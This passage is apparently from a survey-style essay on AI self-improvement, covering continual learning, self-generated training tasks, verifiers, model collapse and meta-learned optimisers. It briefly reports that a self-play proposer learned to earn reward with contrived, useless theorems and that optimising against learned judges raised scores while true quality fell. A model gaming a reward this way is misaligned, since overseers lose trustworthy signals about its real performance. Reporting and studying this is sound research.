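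Zweiger and colleagues also let a smaller model choose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% before the outer loop to 72.5% afterwards. However, the researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings, and human-designed settings solved all eight.

In a further test, the model received passages one after another and updated itself on each. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. This was probably because each update ran without the earlier material. The weights probably had enough space, given how well the model learned 200 passages together. *STABLE* (2025) proposes a gate that evaluates every self-edit and blocks or weakens those that would damage existing knowledge. The trade-off from the one-weight example applies here too, since a gate strict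 enough to prevent all damage would also block some useful learning.

SEAL is slow to train because the outer loop has to fine-tune and test a model to judge each self-edit. Each evaluation took 30 to 45 seconds, and one round of 750 trials took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips. Each passage also came with questions and correct answers, which a model learning on the job would not have. It would need some other way to tell which self-edits had helped.

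### Agents that design their own memory

Storing memories in external files avoids catastrophic forgetting in the weights because the weights never change. The difficulty is deciding what to save and how to find it again. People usually design these memory systems by hand. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) describes ALMA, a system that automates the design.

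ALMA's outer loop uses GPT-5 to write memory systems as Python code. Each system needs one function that updates the memory after an attempt at a task and another that retrieves useful material before the next attempt. At each step, GPT-5 examines up to five earlier designs and their test logs, proposes changes, writes the code and debugs it. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, then fills the new memory by attempting one set of tasks and uses that memory on another set. All designs go into an archive. Successful designs are more likely to be chosen as starting points for the next step, but those GPT-5 has already used often become less likely to be chosen. The search took 11 steps and produced 43 designs.

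Xiong and colleagues ran a separate search for each of four text-based games. GPT-5-nano succeeded in 6.1% of tasks on average with no memory, 8.6% with the best design by people and 12.3% with the learned designs. The researchers then gave the same designs to a stronger model, GPT-5-mini:

| Memory | Household tasks | Text adventures | Rule-changing puzzles | Dungeon game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
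| None | 67.6% | 60.5% | 21.4% | 15.0% | 41.1% |
| Retrieve the most similar past attempt | 80.0% | 67.0% | 30.9% | 16.7% | 48.6% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, a running list of lessons | 78.6% | 57.8% | 38.0% | 11.7% | 46.5% |
| ALMA | 87.1% | 75.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 53.9% |

According to the abstract, the learned designs beat human ones on all benchmarks, but on the puzzles ALMA lost to Dynamic Cheatsheet when using GPT-5-mini and tied for first when using GPT-5-nano. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The overall advantage looks real, and it was larger with the stronger model. Adding memory does not always help, though. With ReasoningBank, another human design, GPT-5-mini averaged 40.1%, slightly worse than with no memory.

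The search also tailored each memory design to its game. Designs for household tasks and text adventures stored details such as where objects were and how rooms connected. Those for the puzzles and the dungeon game stored strategies and plans.

*Oral Session II* (2026) lists ALMA as a talk at the workshop on recursive self-improvement at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The system is at most an early step toward such self-improvement. GPT-5 writes the memory designs, but the designs don't make GPT-5 better at writing them. The search for designs also ends before deployment. After that, an agent can keep adding to its memory but can't change how the memory is designed. Xiong and colleagues say that testing designs during use would have required too much computation.

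### Whether continual learning is the missing piece

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who writes about AI, argues that the lack of continual learning keeps models from replacing most office workers. He says people become valuable in a job by building up context and learning from their mistakes over months, and he doubts that written instructions can substitute for that practice. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a more basic objection. He thinks an intelligent agent should learn from the consequences of its own actions throughout its life, with no separate training phase, and that models built on imitating human text lack this ability. Karpathy also cites the lack of continual learning as one reason he puts human-level AI about a decade away. Others reply that long contexts, good notes and frequent retraining may together be enough.

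Long context is the simplest of these substitutes, but memory and computation limit it. If a worker takes in 100,000 tokens a day, ten days would fill 330 gigabytes of cache in the 80-layer transformer, and a working year of 250 days would fill about 8 terabytes. By the end of that year, the model would also have to search 25 million stored tokens for every new one. Developers can compress the cache or search only part of it, but the passkey results suggest what compression may lose. With current attention designs, long context looks adequate for days of work but doubtful for years.

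The evidence for notes is stronger. GPT-5-mini improved by almost 13 points with ALMA's designs while its weights stayed the same, so a frozen model can get better with experience. The distribution of the gains still gives Patel's view some support. Scores rose by 19.5 and 14.5 points in the two games where the notes mostly recorded facts about places and objects, but by 11.9 and 5 points in the two that depended on strategy. Perhaps notes convey facts more easily than skills. Four games of unequal difficulty can't establish that, and a stronger model might make better use of the same strategic notes.

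SEAL provides some support for frequent retraining, since it retained much more than the untrained model when it learned 200 passages in one run. A company could collect experience for a few weeks and then train on old and new material together, which should cause less forgetting than a long series of separate updates. But Tandon and colleagues point out that even a chatbot retrained every hour would be the same for all its users at any moment. An assistant that has to learn one firm's habits, or keep one client's affairs private, would need its own weights or its own notes.

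None of these methods fully answers Sutton's objection. Test-time training and Titans learn to predict or reproduce their input, and SEAL learns from passages that people chose, with questions attached. ALMA comes closer because its agents record what happened when they acted, but those records don't change the agents' weights. A perfect store for text would therefore not settle his objection, which is about more than memory.

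Patel seems right that current methods fall short of how people learn in most office jobs, but the evidence doesn't show that a worker has to learn that way to be useful. Recursive self-improvement requires it even less. Chen and colleagues note that refined answers vanish at the end of an episode, but that applies to a single model, whereas a laboratory can preserve a better training method in code and use it to build the next model. The limit still matters for research that takes longer than a session but has to finish before the next training run, because an agent that spends three months on one problem can store what it learns about which experiments tend to fail only in its context and its notes.

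## Training tasks and the signal for what counts as better

SEAL could learn to write better notes only because each passage came with questions and correct answers. A system that keeps improving itself likewise needs a steady supply of new tasks that are hard enough to teach it something, and a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an output or a change is better. The system stops learning when it runs out of such tasks, and it learns the wrong things if the verifier is faulty.

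### Tasks at the right difficulty

Developers commonly train models to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In GRPO, a popular version, the weight given to each attempt is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

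Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 16 about 98% of the time. As the model improves, problems that used to be informative become too easy, so it needs new ones.

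People are the most direct source of training tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 tasks built by experts. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points on all six outside benchmarks, including four released after the experts had finished. On a benchmark of software projects that take several hours, it completed 5 of 20, up from 1. A fairly small set of good tasks can evidently improve a model considerably. But the behaviours that changed were those the tasks and reward favoured, so the experts had largely decided what the model would learn.

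### Clune's programme

Jeff Clune, who later worked on ALMA, proposed automating this work too in *AI-GAs* (2019). His "AI-generating algorithm" would produce general AI from simple beginnings by searching for network architectures, meta-learning the learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which agents learn. He considered generating environments the least studied of the three and probably the hardest.

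Clune argues mainly from the history of machine learning, in which learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, for example in computer vision. He also cites evolution as proof that a simple algorithm can produce intelligence. Intelligence was not a goal of evolution, but each new organism created opportunities for others, as gazelles did for cheetahs. Clune concedes that this took an unfathomable amount of computation, so the example shows that the approach can work, but not that anyone has enough computing power to use it.

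POET, a system Clune helped build, applied the idea to simulated robots that cross obstacle courses. It starts with one easy course and one robot. When the robot does well enough, POET copies the course with small changes and keeps the new version only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots. The best robot for the new course then trains on it, while training continues on the old courses. Robots can also move between courses, and a robot from another course often got past an obstacle that the course's own robot had failed to pass.

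POET could vary only the hills, gaps and tree stumps in its environments, so it could never have produced a door or a game of chess. Clune proposed generating environments with a neural network, which can in principle produce any kind of data. Such a generator needs a reward that favors useful environments, but Clune wrote that he did not know what that reward should be. Rewarding novelty alone seemed unlikely to work.

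### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that trains on programming exercises it invents. The same model acts as a proposer, which writes the exercises, and a solver, which attempts them. A code executor runs the programs in Python to produce the correct answers.

Every exercise has a program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one. With an input of 3, its output is 7. There are three types of exercise:

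- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the 3, and predicts the 7.
- **Abduction:** it sees the program and the 7, and finds an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** it sees several input-output pairs and a short description, and writes the program. Further pairs, which it has not seen, test the result.

One round of training goes as follows:

1. The proposer looks at some earlier exercises and writes different ones.
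2. Python runs each program twice. The exercise is valid only if the program works, avoids certain unsafe packages and gives the same output both times.
3. The solver attempts each valid exercise several times, and Python checks its answers.
4. The proposer earns 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate.
5. The solver earns 1 for each correct answer, and reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

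The proposer's reward is highest for exercises that the solver can barely do, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. If the solver makes eight attempts, an exercise it gets right once earns the proposer 0.875, and one it gets right four times earns 0.5.

The researchers tested the trained models on standard problems in programming and mathematics:

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Human-curated problems | Code | Mathematics | Average |
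|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, before training | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| CodeR1, trained on code | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on mathematics | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero, from Qwen2.5-Coder | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The rise of 15 points in mathematics is striking because all the exercises were about code. The lead over Open-Reasoner-Zero is less impressive, since that model started from the general version of Qwen2.5. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it averaged 46.8 and scored below Open-Reasoner-Zero. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

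Training the proposer mattered little. The general model improved from 39.8 to 45.4 when the researchers trained only the solver, and to 46.8 when they trained both roles. Most of the benefit therefore came from a large supply of checked exercises, rather than from learning to write better ones.

Absolute Zero uses "zero data" only in the sense that it doesn't need a hand-written problem set. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and people chose Python, the three types of exercise and the rules for a valid exercise. Removing the need for a hand-written problem set is useful, but Clune's programme requires much more.

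### How self-made tasks run out

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, ran a similar loop for longer with a 4-billion-parameter model. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems, then more slowly until about step 440 as the proposer reused old ones, and then it stagnated. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the training pool. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside the loop.

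A proposer can also keep producing new problems that are useless. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied this in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Over long runs, the proposer learned to earn its reward with artificially complicated theorems that did not help the solver. The researchers had the model also act as a guide, scoring each new problem for elegance and for relevance to a set of unsolved target problems. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. The guide helped, but it steered the loop towards existing targets, so this was not the open-ended search that Clune had in mind.

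In theory, such a loop can keep proving new theorems. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network and let the problem-writer move at random between neighbours. They show that if the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially. Their result relies on assumptions about how well a trained prover handles theorems near those it already knows, and the stagnation Pu and colleagues found suggests that real models may not satisfy these assumptions for long. Chen and Li also had to add a measure of diversity to discourage artificially complex theorems.

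### What each verifier lets through

The survey by Chen and colleagues ranks verifiers by reliability. The more reliable ones generally apply to fewer kinds of work, and each lets through its own kind of error:

| Verifier | What it checks | Errors that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier, such as a proof checker | Whether every step obeys the rules | A valid proof of the wrong statement, or of a pointless one |
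| Execution, such as a test suite or benchmark | Whether the output is right in the cases tried | Faults in other cases, and right answers reached by luck or bad reasoning |
| Learned judge, such as a reward model | Whether the output resembles work that people preferred | Errors that look good or exceed the judge's competence |
| The model's own confidence or consistency | Whether the model agrees with itself | Mistakes that it makes every time |

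A proof checker never accepts a false proof, so a system can train against it indefinitely without learning false mathematics. But someone still has to state the right theorem. Bailey and colleagues' contrived problems could have valid proofs and still be the wrong theorems to train on.

Tests are weaker because they cover only some cases. If every list in a test suite contains distinct numbers, a sorting function that deletes duplicates will pass. Rewarding a model only for its final answer has a similar weakness, because its reasoning goes unchecked. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that such rewards do not ensure that a model's written reasoning supports its answer, or even that the answer depends on it. Judging each step can help, but labelling steps takes far more work than checking answers.

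Learned judges can score a much wider range of tasks. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which language models agreed with human judges about 80% of the time but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. A 20% error rate might be tolerable for ranking finished work, but training is riskier because it reinforces whatever scores well, including outputs the judge overrates. In research on reward models that the survey cites, true quality rose at first and then fell as optimisation against the judge continued.

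Self-assessment is the cheapest signal and the easiest to satisfy without being right. Pu and colleagues tested one form of it by rewarding each answer according to how many of 16 attempts agreed with it. If all 16 give the same wrong answer, they all earn full marks. The researchers compared this with rewards from the code executor, both with and without a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. They did this in Python and in a tiny artificial language in which outputs are never ambiguous. These are shares of correct answers on test problems:

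| Filter on exercises | Reward for answers | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Executor | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Executor | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Without the filter, agreement led the model to settle on shared wrong answers in both languages. The executor also failed in Python, because the pool filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, so even a correct prediction might not match. With the filter on, agreement worked almost as well as the executor.

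A signal's reliability therefore depends on the questions as well as on its place in the ranking. The filter was itself an execution check, so this result doesn't show that a model can do without outside checks. The filter also had to be strict. When it let in 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between agreement and correctness during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems barely changed, so test scores alone would not have given early warning. At 40%, accuracy fell to 0.004.

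Chen and colleagues report that self-improvement has been strongest where verifiers are most reliable, though they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. They also point out that no verifier on the list checks whether the goal is still worth pursuing, which matters most when choosing research questions.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the degradation that can occur when each generation of models trains on the outputs of the one before. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known result in *Nature* in 2024. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of it, such models lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution and then degenerate.

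A simple example shows why the rare cases go first:

1. A certain expression occurs in one of every 1,000 real sentences, and the first model learns this frequency exactly.
2. The model writes 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression.
3. The next model trains only on those sentences. If the expression is missing, the model learns a frequency of zero and will never use it.
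4. If the expression survives, the next generation runs a similar risk. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%.

Common expressions are unlikely to disappear, so the text becomes more uniform. Real models do worse than this because they also learn the frequencies imperfectly.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse comes from discarding the real data. If developers keep it and add each new batch of synthetic data to the pool, they prevent collapse rather than just delay it. In the example, the original sentence would stay in the pool permanently.

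Random error also stays bounded when new batches are added to the earlier ones instead of replacing them. If sampling one batch contributes a variance of 1, replacement adds roughly another 1 every generation, so the total grows without limit. When batches accumulate, the second makes up only half the pool and contributes (1/2)², or 1/4. The third contributes 1/9, the fourth 1/16, and so on, so the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the argument to a wider range of statistical models.

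*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It finds that collapse generally persists when developers mix real and synthetic data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that bigger models generally degrade more when the synthetic data is poor. However, it compares these models with ones trained on the same amount of purely real data, and a model can be worse than those without getting worse with each generation. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out more broadly that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several different things.

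Research from 2026 has not settled how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, that practical systems don't have to use them, and that nobody knows the minimum amount of outside information needed.

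Gerstgrasser and colleagues' reply seems right about the worst outcome, since developers have no reason to delete their real data. But avoiding collapse only keeps a model from getting worse. To improve from its own outputs, it needs a way to tell which ones are good, which a verifier provides. SEAL and Absolute Zero both use such a signal, so the proofs about unfiltered data don't apply to them directly. However, filtering only removes wrong sentences, so it can't bring back a rare expression that the model has stopped producing.

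### Mathematics, code and work that is hard to check

Progress is fastest in mathematics and code largely because answers are easy to check. A computer can check thousands of answers while a person reads one essay, and it can create a new exercise with a known answer by running a program. It may take years to find out whether a business plan was any good, and the outcome depends partly on luck. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers also choose topics where answers are easy to check because experiments are quicker and easier to publish. Mathematics and code may therefore be ahead partly because researchers have worked on them more.

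The usual substitutes for a verifier don't always work for open-ended tasks. *SARL* (2026) notes that rewards based on majority voting assume a consensus answer, which an open-ended task may not have. According to *R2-Write* (2026), the value of extended reasoning for open-ended writing is largely unexplored.

Another hope is that a model trained on checkable problems will simply become better at everything. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this with a model of 4 billion parameters. They used 5,000 prompts and the same optimiser each time, and changed only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward, which was either an answer checker or a reward model that had learned from human preferences. The last two columns measure the quality of open-ended replies:

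| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics also improved conversation, though some of that gain probably came from the base model learning to give complete answers. The gain then levelled off. General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 and 65.0 on the two conversation tests. Adding more checkable questions is therefore unlikely to close the gap.

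Surprisingly, training on conversation improved performance on mathematics and code about as much as training on mathematics did, even though the reward model never saw a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already contain some knowledge of what correct reasoning looks like. If so, the method still depends on the judgements people made when they stated their preferences.

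A language model also scored the conversation tests, so a model trained by a learned judge may have had an advantage with another learned judge. The gap remained after a correction for length and formatting, with scores of 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard. Conversation is also an easy case among tasks without a right answer, because people can immediately say which reply they prefer. The experiment provides little evidence about research judgement or long-term planning, where preferences take longer to collect.

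### New abilities or sharper old ones

Even in mathematics, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. If training raises pass@1 to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it was already able to solve the problem before training.

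Yue and colleagues used this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and that the set of solvable problems often shrank during training. Six training algorithms performed similarly. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new patterns of reasoning. But it is of little help to a leading laboratory because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the best models have no stronger model to learn from.

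One weakness of the test is that it counts lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. A base model can therefore look capable when given enough attempts, even if it has no method for solving the problems. Yin and colleagues found that their trained models beat the base model on AIME for every number of attempts up to 32, but this doesn't show whether they would still do so with hundreds.

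*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple skills that the model can then combine. If a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it will solve the whole problem about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the long problem 21% of the time. In practice this is a new ability, even though the model already had the skill needed for each step.

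Other findings support the view that training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment in which starting a Qwen3 model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. But the paper's subtitle attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make", so training may also add a little that is new.

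Researchers who disagree about whether training can give a model new abilities still accept that a model can't learn from a problem on which every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason standard training stays within the base model's limits, and claims that a curriculum can extend those limits. On present evidence, training on a fixed set of problems mostly improves abilities the model already has. Training on a sequence of problems that builds up from solvable parts can probably go further, but a person or program has to keep supplying the next problem.

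## Why the outer loop is hard to optimise

The outer loop has to use a verifier's score to choose the next change to the learning procedure. This is much harder than ordinary training because producing one score may take an entire training run, and the gradient of that score is often useless.

### One update, one whole run

Ordinary training updates the weights after every batch of examples. An outer loop that tunes the learning rate, meaning the size of each step, has to train a new network to the end before each update. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that the outer loop may need thousands of updates, so the search takes thousands of times as much computation as one run. If a run takes a day, 1,000 updates take almost three years. Extra computers can't do the updates in parallel, because each one starts from the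 result of the last.

Optimising the outer loop also takes a lot of memory. To work out how the final loss depends on an early step, the computer goes backwards through the run, which requires the weights from every step. Storing 100 million weights at four bytes each for 10,000 steps takes 4 terabytes. The computer can store fewer steps and recompute the rest, but that makes the run slower. MAML largely avoided both problems because its inner loop was only a few steps long.

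### The smallest case

Take a single weight x with the loss x²/2, starting at x = 1. The gradient is x, so each step at learning rate r multiplies x by (1 − r). After 100 steps,

x = (1 − r)^100

and the loss is (1 − r)^200 / 2. The outer loop has only r to choose, and the derivative of the final loss with respect to r is

−100 × (1 − r)^199

| Learning rate r | Final loss | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
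| 0.01 | 0.067 | −13.5 |
| 0.5 | about 10^-61 | about −10^-58 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | about 10^8 | about 10^10 |

At a learning rate of r = 0.01, the derivative gives the outer loop a usable signal to raise r. At r = 0.5, the derivative is so small that it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The final loss is excellent there, but the derivative gives the outer loop no signal to move r towards 1, which would have reached the minimum in one step. At r = 2.1, every step overshoots and leaves x further from the minimum, so the derivative explodes to about 17 billion. Even if the outer loop moved r by only a millionth of that, r would change by about 17,000. Long runs make this worse, since the derivative at r = 2.1 is only 61 after 10 steps.

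Scoring the loss throughout the run helps with vanishing gradients. At r = 0.5, the derivative of the summed losses is −0.89, because a higher rate would have lowered the early losses. Scoring this way doesn't help with exploding gradients.

*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) derives the same kind of formula for networks with many weights. The formula contains a product with one factor per step, which can grow exponentially with the length of the run. A real network also has both steep and shallow directions, so a single learning rate can be too high for some and too low for others.

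The outer gradient can be enormous even when training doesn't diverge. Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness held fixed. The runs started out alike but produced drastically different networks. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes this as chaos and finds the same problem in physics simulations. An exact gradient is little use in such cases because it is only valid for changes too small to matter.

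### Cutting the run short

The simplest remedy is truncation, in which the outer loop bases each update on only a short stretch of training, perhaps 50 steps. This takes less compute, and the product has fewer factors, so it is less likely to explode, but truncation also biases the outer loop towards quick gains.

A loss with two weights shows how the bias arises:

x²/2 + 0.01 × y²/2

The x direction is steep, and y is shallow. Suppose x starts at its best value, 0, but random noise with a variance of 1 in its gradient keeps pushing it away. Meanwhile y starts at 10 and has a long way to go. Here are the expected losses for two ways of setting the learning rate:

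| Learning rate | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 1, then 0.1 for the last 20 steps | 0.91 | 0.035 |

The low learning rate damps the noise in x immediately but hardly moves y. An outer loop that compares rates over the next 10 steps will therefore choose the low rate every time. The better plan is to keep the rate higher while y makes progress, despite the noise in x, and lower it near the end, but the benefit doesn't appear until then.

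Wu and colleagues found this effect in real networks. With a horizon of 100 steps, typical of research at the time, the outer loop set learning rates several orders of magnitude too low, and the results were far worse than with a hand-tuned fixed rate. In an experiment by Metz and colleagues, the learning rate started close to the best value, and severe truncation moved it away. The sum of the short-run gradients tended to point opposite to the true gradient.

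Truncating training runs does no harm if the learner will only take a few steps, as in MAML's tests with one or five pictures. Otherwise, their length has to be a compromise. *L-SR1* (2025), which trained an optimiser on simple quadratic problems, got better results from runs of intermediate length than from very short or very long ones.

### Random changes instead of gradients

Evolution strategies avoid working backwards through the run altogether. One update goes as follows:

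1. Add a small random change to the outer loop's settings, and run the learning procedure.
2. Subtract the same change from the original settings, and run it again.
3. Repeat with many other random changes.
4. Move the settings towards the versions that ended with lower losses, in proportion to the differences.

This method estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average loss over nearby settings. Smoothing evens out the sudden jumps that make exact gradients useless. The method uses only the losses, so the computer doesn't have to store the run.

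Estimating the gradient from pairs of runs takes many runs, because each pair measures the slope in only one random direction. For an outer loop with 1,000 settings, even using 1,000 pairs (2,000 runs) for a single update leaves a random error about as large as the gradient itself, assuming that the loss is roughly linear nearby.

Backpropagation gives a more precise gradient estimate than evolution strategies while gradients remain moderate, so Metz and colleagues computed both estimates and gave more weight to whichever was less noisy. The variance of the backpropagation estimate was about five orders of magnitude smaller at first, but about twenty orders of magnitude larger later in training.

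*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (2021) combines random changes with partial runs. The outer loop updates after each short segment but keeps a running total of the random changes it made in earlier segments, so it can credit those changes with effects that appear only later. This removes the truncation bias, although the estimates are still noisy.

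Another remedy is a curriculum that starts with short runs and gradually lengthens them. If the runs lengthen too soon, the learner's failures swamp the useful signal. Starting every run from a random network also uses much of the computation on early steps that the learner already handles well. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, save a run's state at its lowest loss and start 80% of later runs from a saved state. Training was unstable with this change alone, so they also had the learner imitate a hand-designed optimiser at first and take over gradually. The method therefore depends on people having already designed a good optimiser.

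### VeLO

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual choice for language models is AdamW, a hand-designed rule that scales each weight's step using running averages of that weight's gradients and their squares. A learned optimiser replaces such a rule with a small neural network.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) trained a learned optimiser at Google with about 4,000 TPU-months of computing, over four weeks on up to 4,000 chips. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) later estimated that this was roughly ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. VeLO has one network for each block of weights. This network takes the training loss and how much of the run remains as inputs, and generates the weights of a much smaller network, which computes the update for each weight.

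The training tasks were randomly generated combinations of a network, a dataset and a loss function. They included image classifiers, small transformers, recurrent networks and other learned optimisers. The outer loop used evolution strategies on complete runs and averaged each update over 10,000 to 40,000 tasks. A curriculum made the tasks larger and the runs longer over time. The outer loop sampled quick tasks more often than slow ones to save computation.

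Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO needed no tuning. On their own benchmark of 83 small tasks, it was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, more than four times faster on about half, and more than 16 times faster on 14%. It also matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group.

The VeLO paper also reports the optimiser's failures. VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. On a model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimiser. Almost all of its training tasks were less than 5% of the size at which these problems began. It had also never been trained on reinforcement learning, and in one such test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with it learned only to stand still.

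Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four MLCommons tasks. They compared it with five hand-designed optimisers at default settings, which should have favoured VeLO. Within the time limit, Adam reached the target for training loss or accuracy on all four tasks, and VeLO reached it on one. On new data, VeLO reached three targets and Adam reached one. They suggest that VeLO did better there partly because its looser fit to the training data limited overfitting.

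They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. A user has to tell it how many steps the run will last, and this number affected the results. When they gave it 75% of the true length, VeLO reached the training target on one task and missed it on another. With the full length, it missed the target on the first task and reached it on the second. The objection is valid but fairly mild, since the learning-rate schedules of the Adam-type optimisers also needed a run length.

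Four tasks are too few to rank optimisers in general, but they are enough to cast serious doubt on whether VeLO's large speed advantage holds outside its own benchmark. Training VeLO took a lot of compute, which would be worthwhile only if VeLO then saved time on many new tasks. It performed poorly on large models, where saving time would have been most valuable.

### Learned and hand-designed optimisers since VeLO

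The compute needed to train a learned optimiser has since fallen sharply. Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2 in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tiny image-classification tasks. It remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than the networks in its training tasks, and beat both VeLO and tuned AdamW.

However, Celo2 learns less than VeLO did. People still set its learning rate and schedule, and it borrows a central step from Muon, a hand-designed optimiser from 2024. Muon approximately orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix as a whole, which strengthens directions that would otherwise receive very small updates. Celo2 applies the same operation to the output of its learned network. Moudgil and colleagues call the result "competitive" with Muon.

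Huang and colleagues trained the same design using their saved states and imitation of Muon. The improved version beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but lost to Muon at 1.3 billion. They acknowledge that their optimisers transfer across model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones, and suggest that training on larger tasks would help.

A learned optimiser also has to run its own network at every step. The one in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) took only 0.87 GPU-hours to train, but on a GPT model each step took 2.3 times as long as with Adam. It would need to cut the number of steps by more than half to match Adam's total training time. Better software reduces this overhead. *PyLO* (2025) reports cutting it by 86 to 88% for earlier learned optimisers, compared with a simple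 implementation.

Hand-designed optimisers have kept improving. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Muon as state of the art for pretraining, and *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports variants that outperform it. Learned optimisers now look like credible rivals to AdamW, but hand-designed ones still seem ahead for large language models. The best results for learned optimisers also come from their developers, which is a reason for caution after VeLO.

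### Letting a language model propose the change

Many researchers now use a language model instead of gradients in the outer loop. The model rewrites the code for the learning procedure, a program scores each new version, and the model uses the scores to propose the next change, as in ALMA's search for memory designs.

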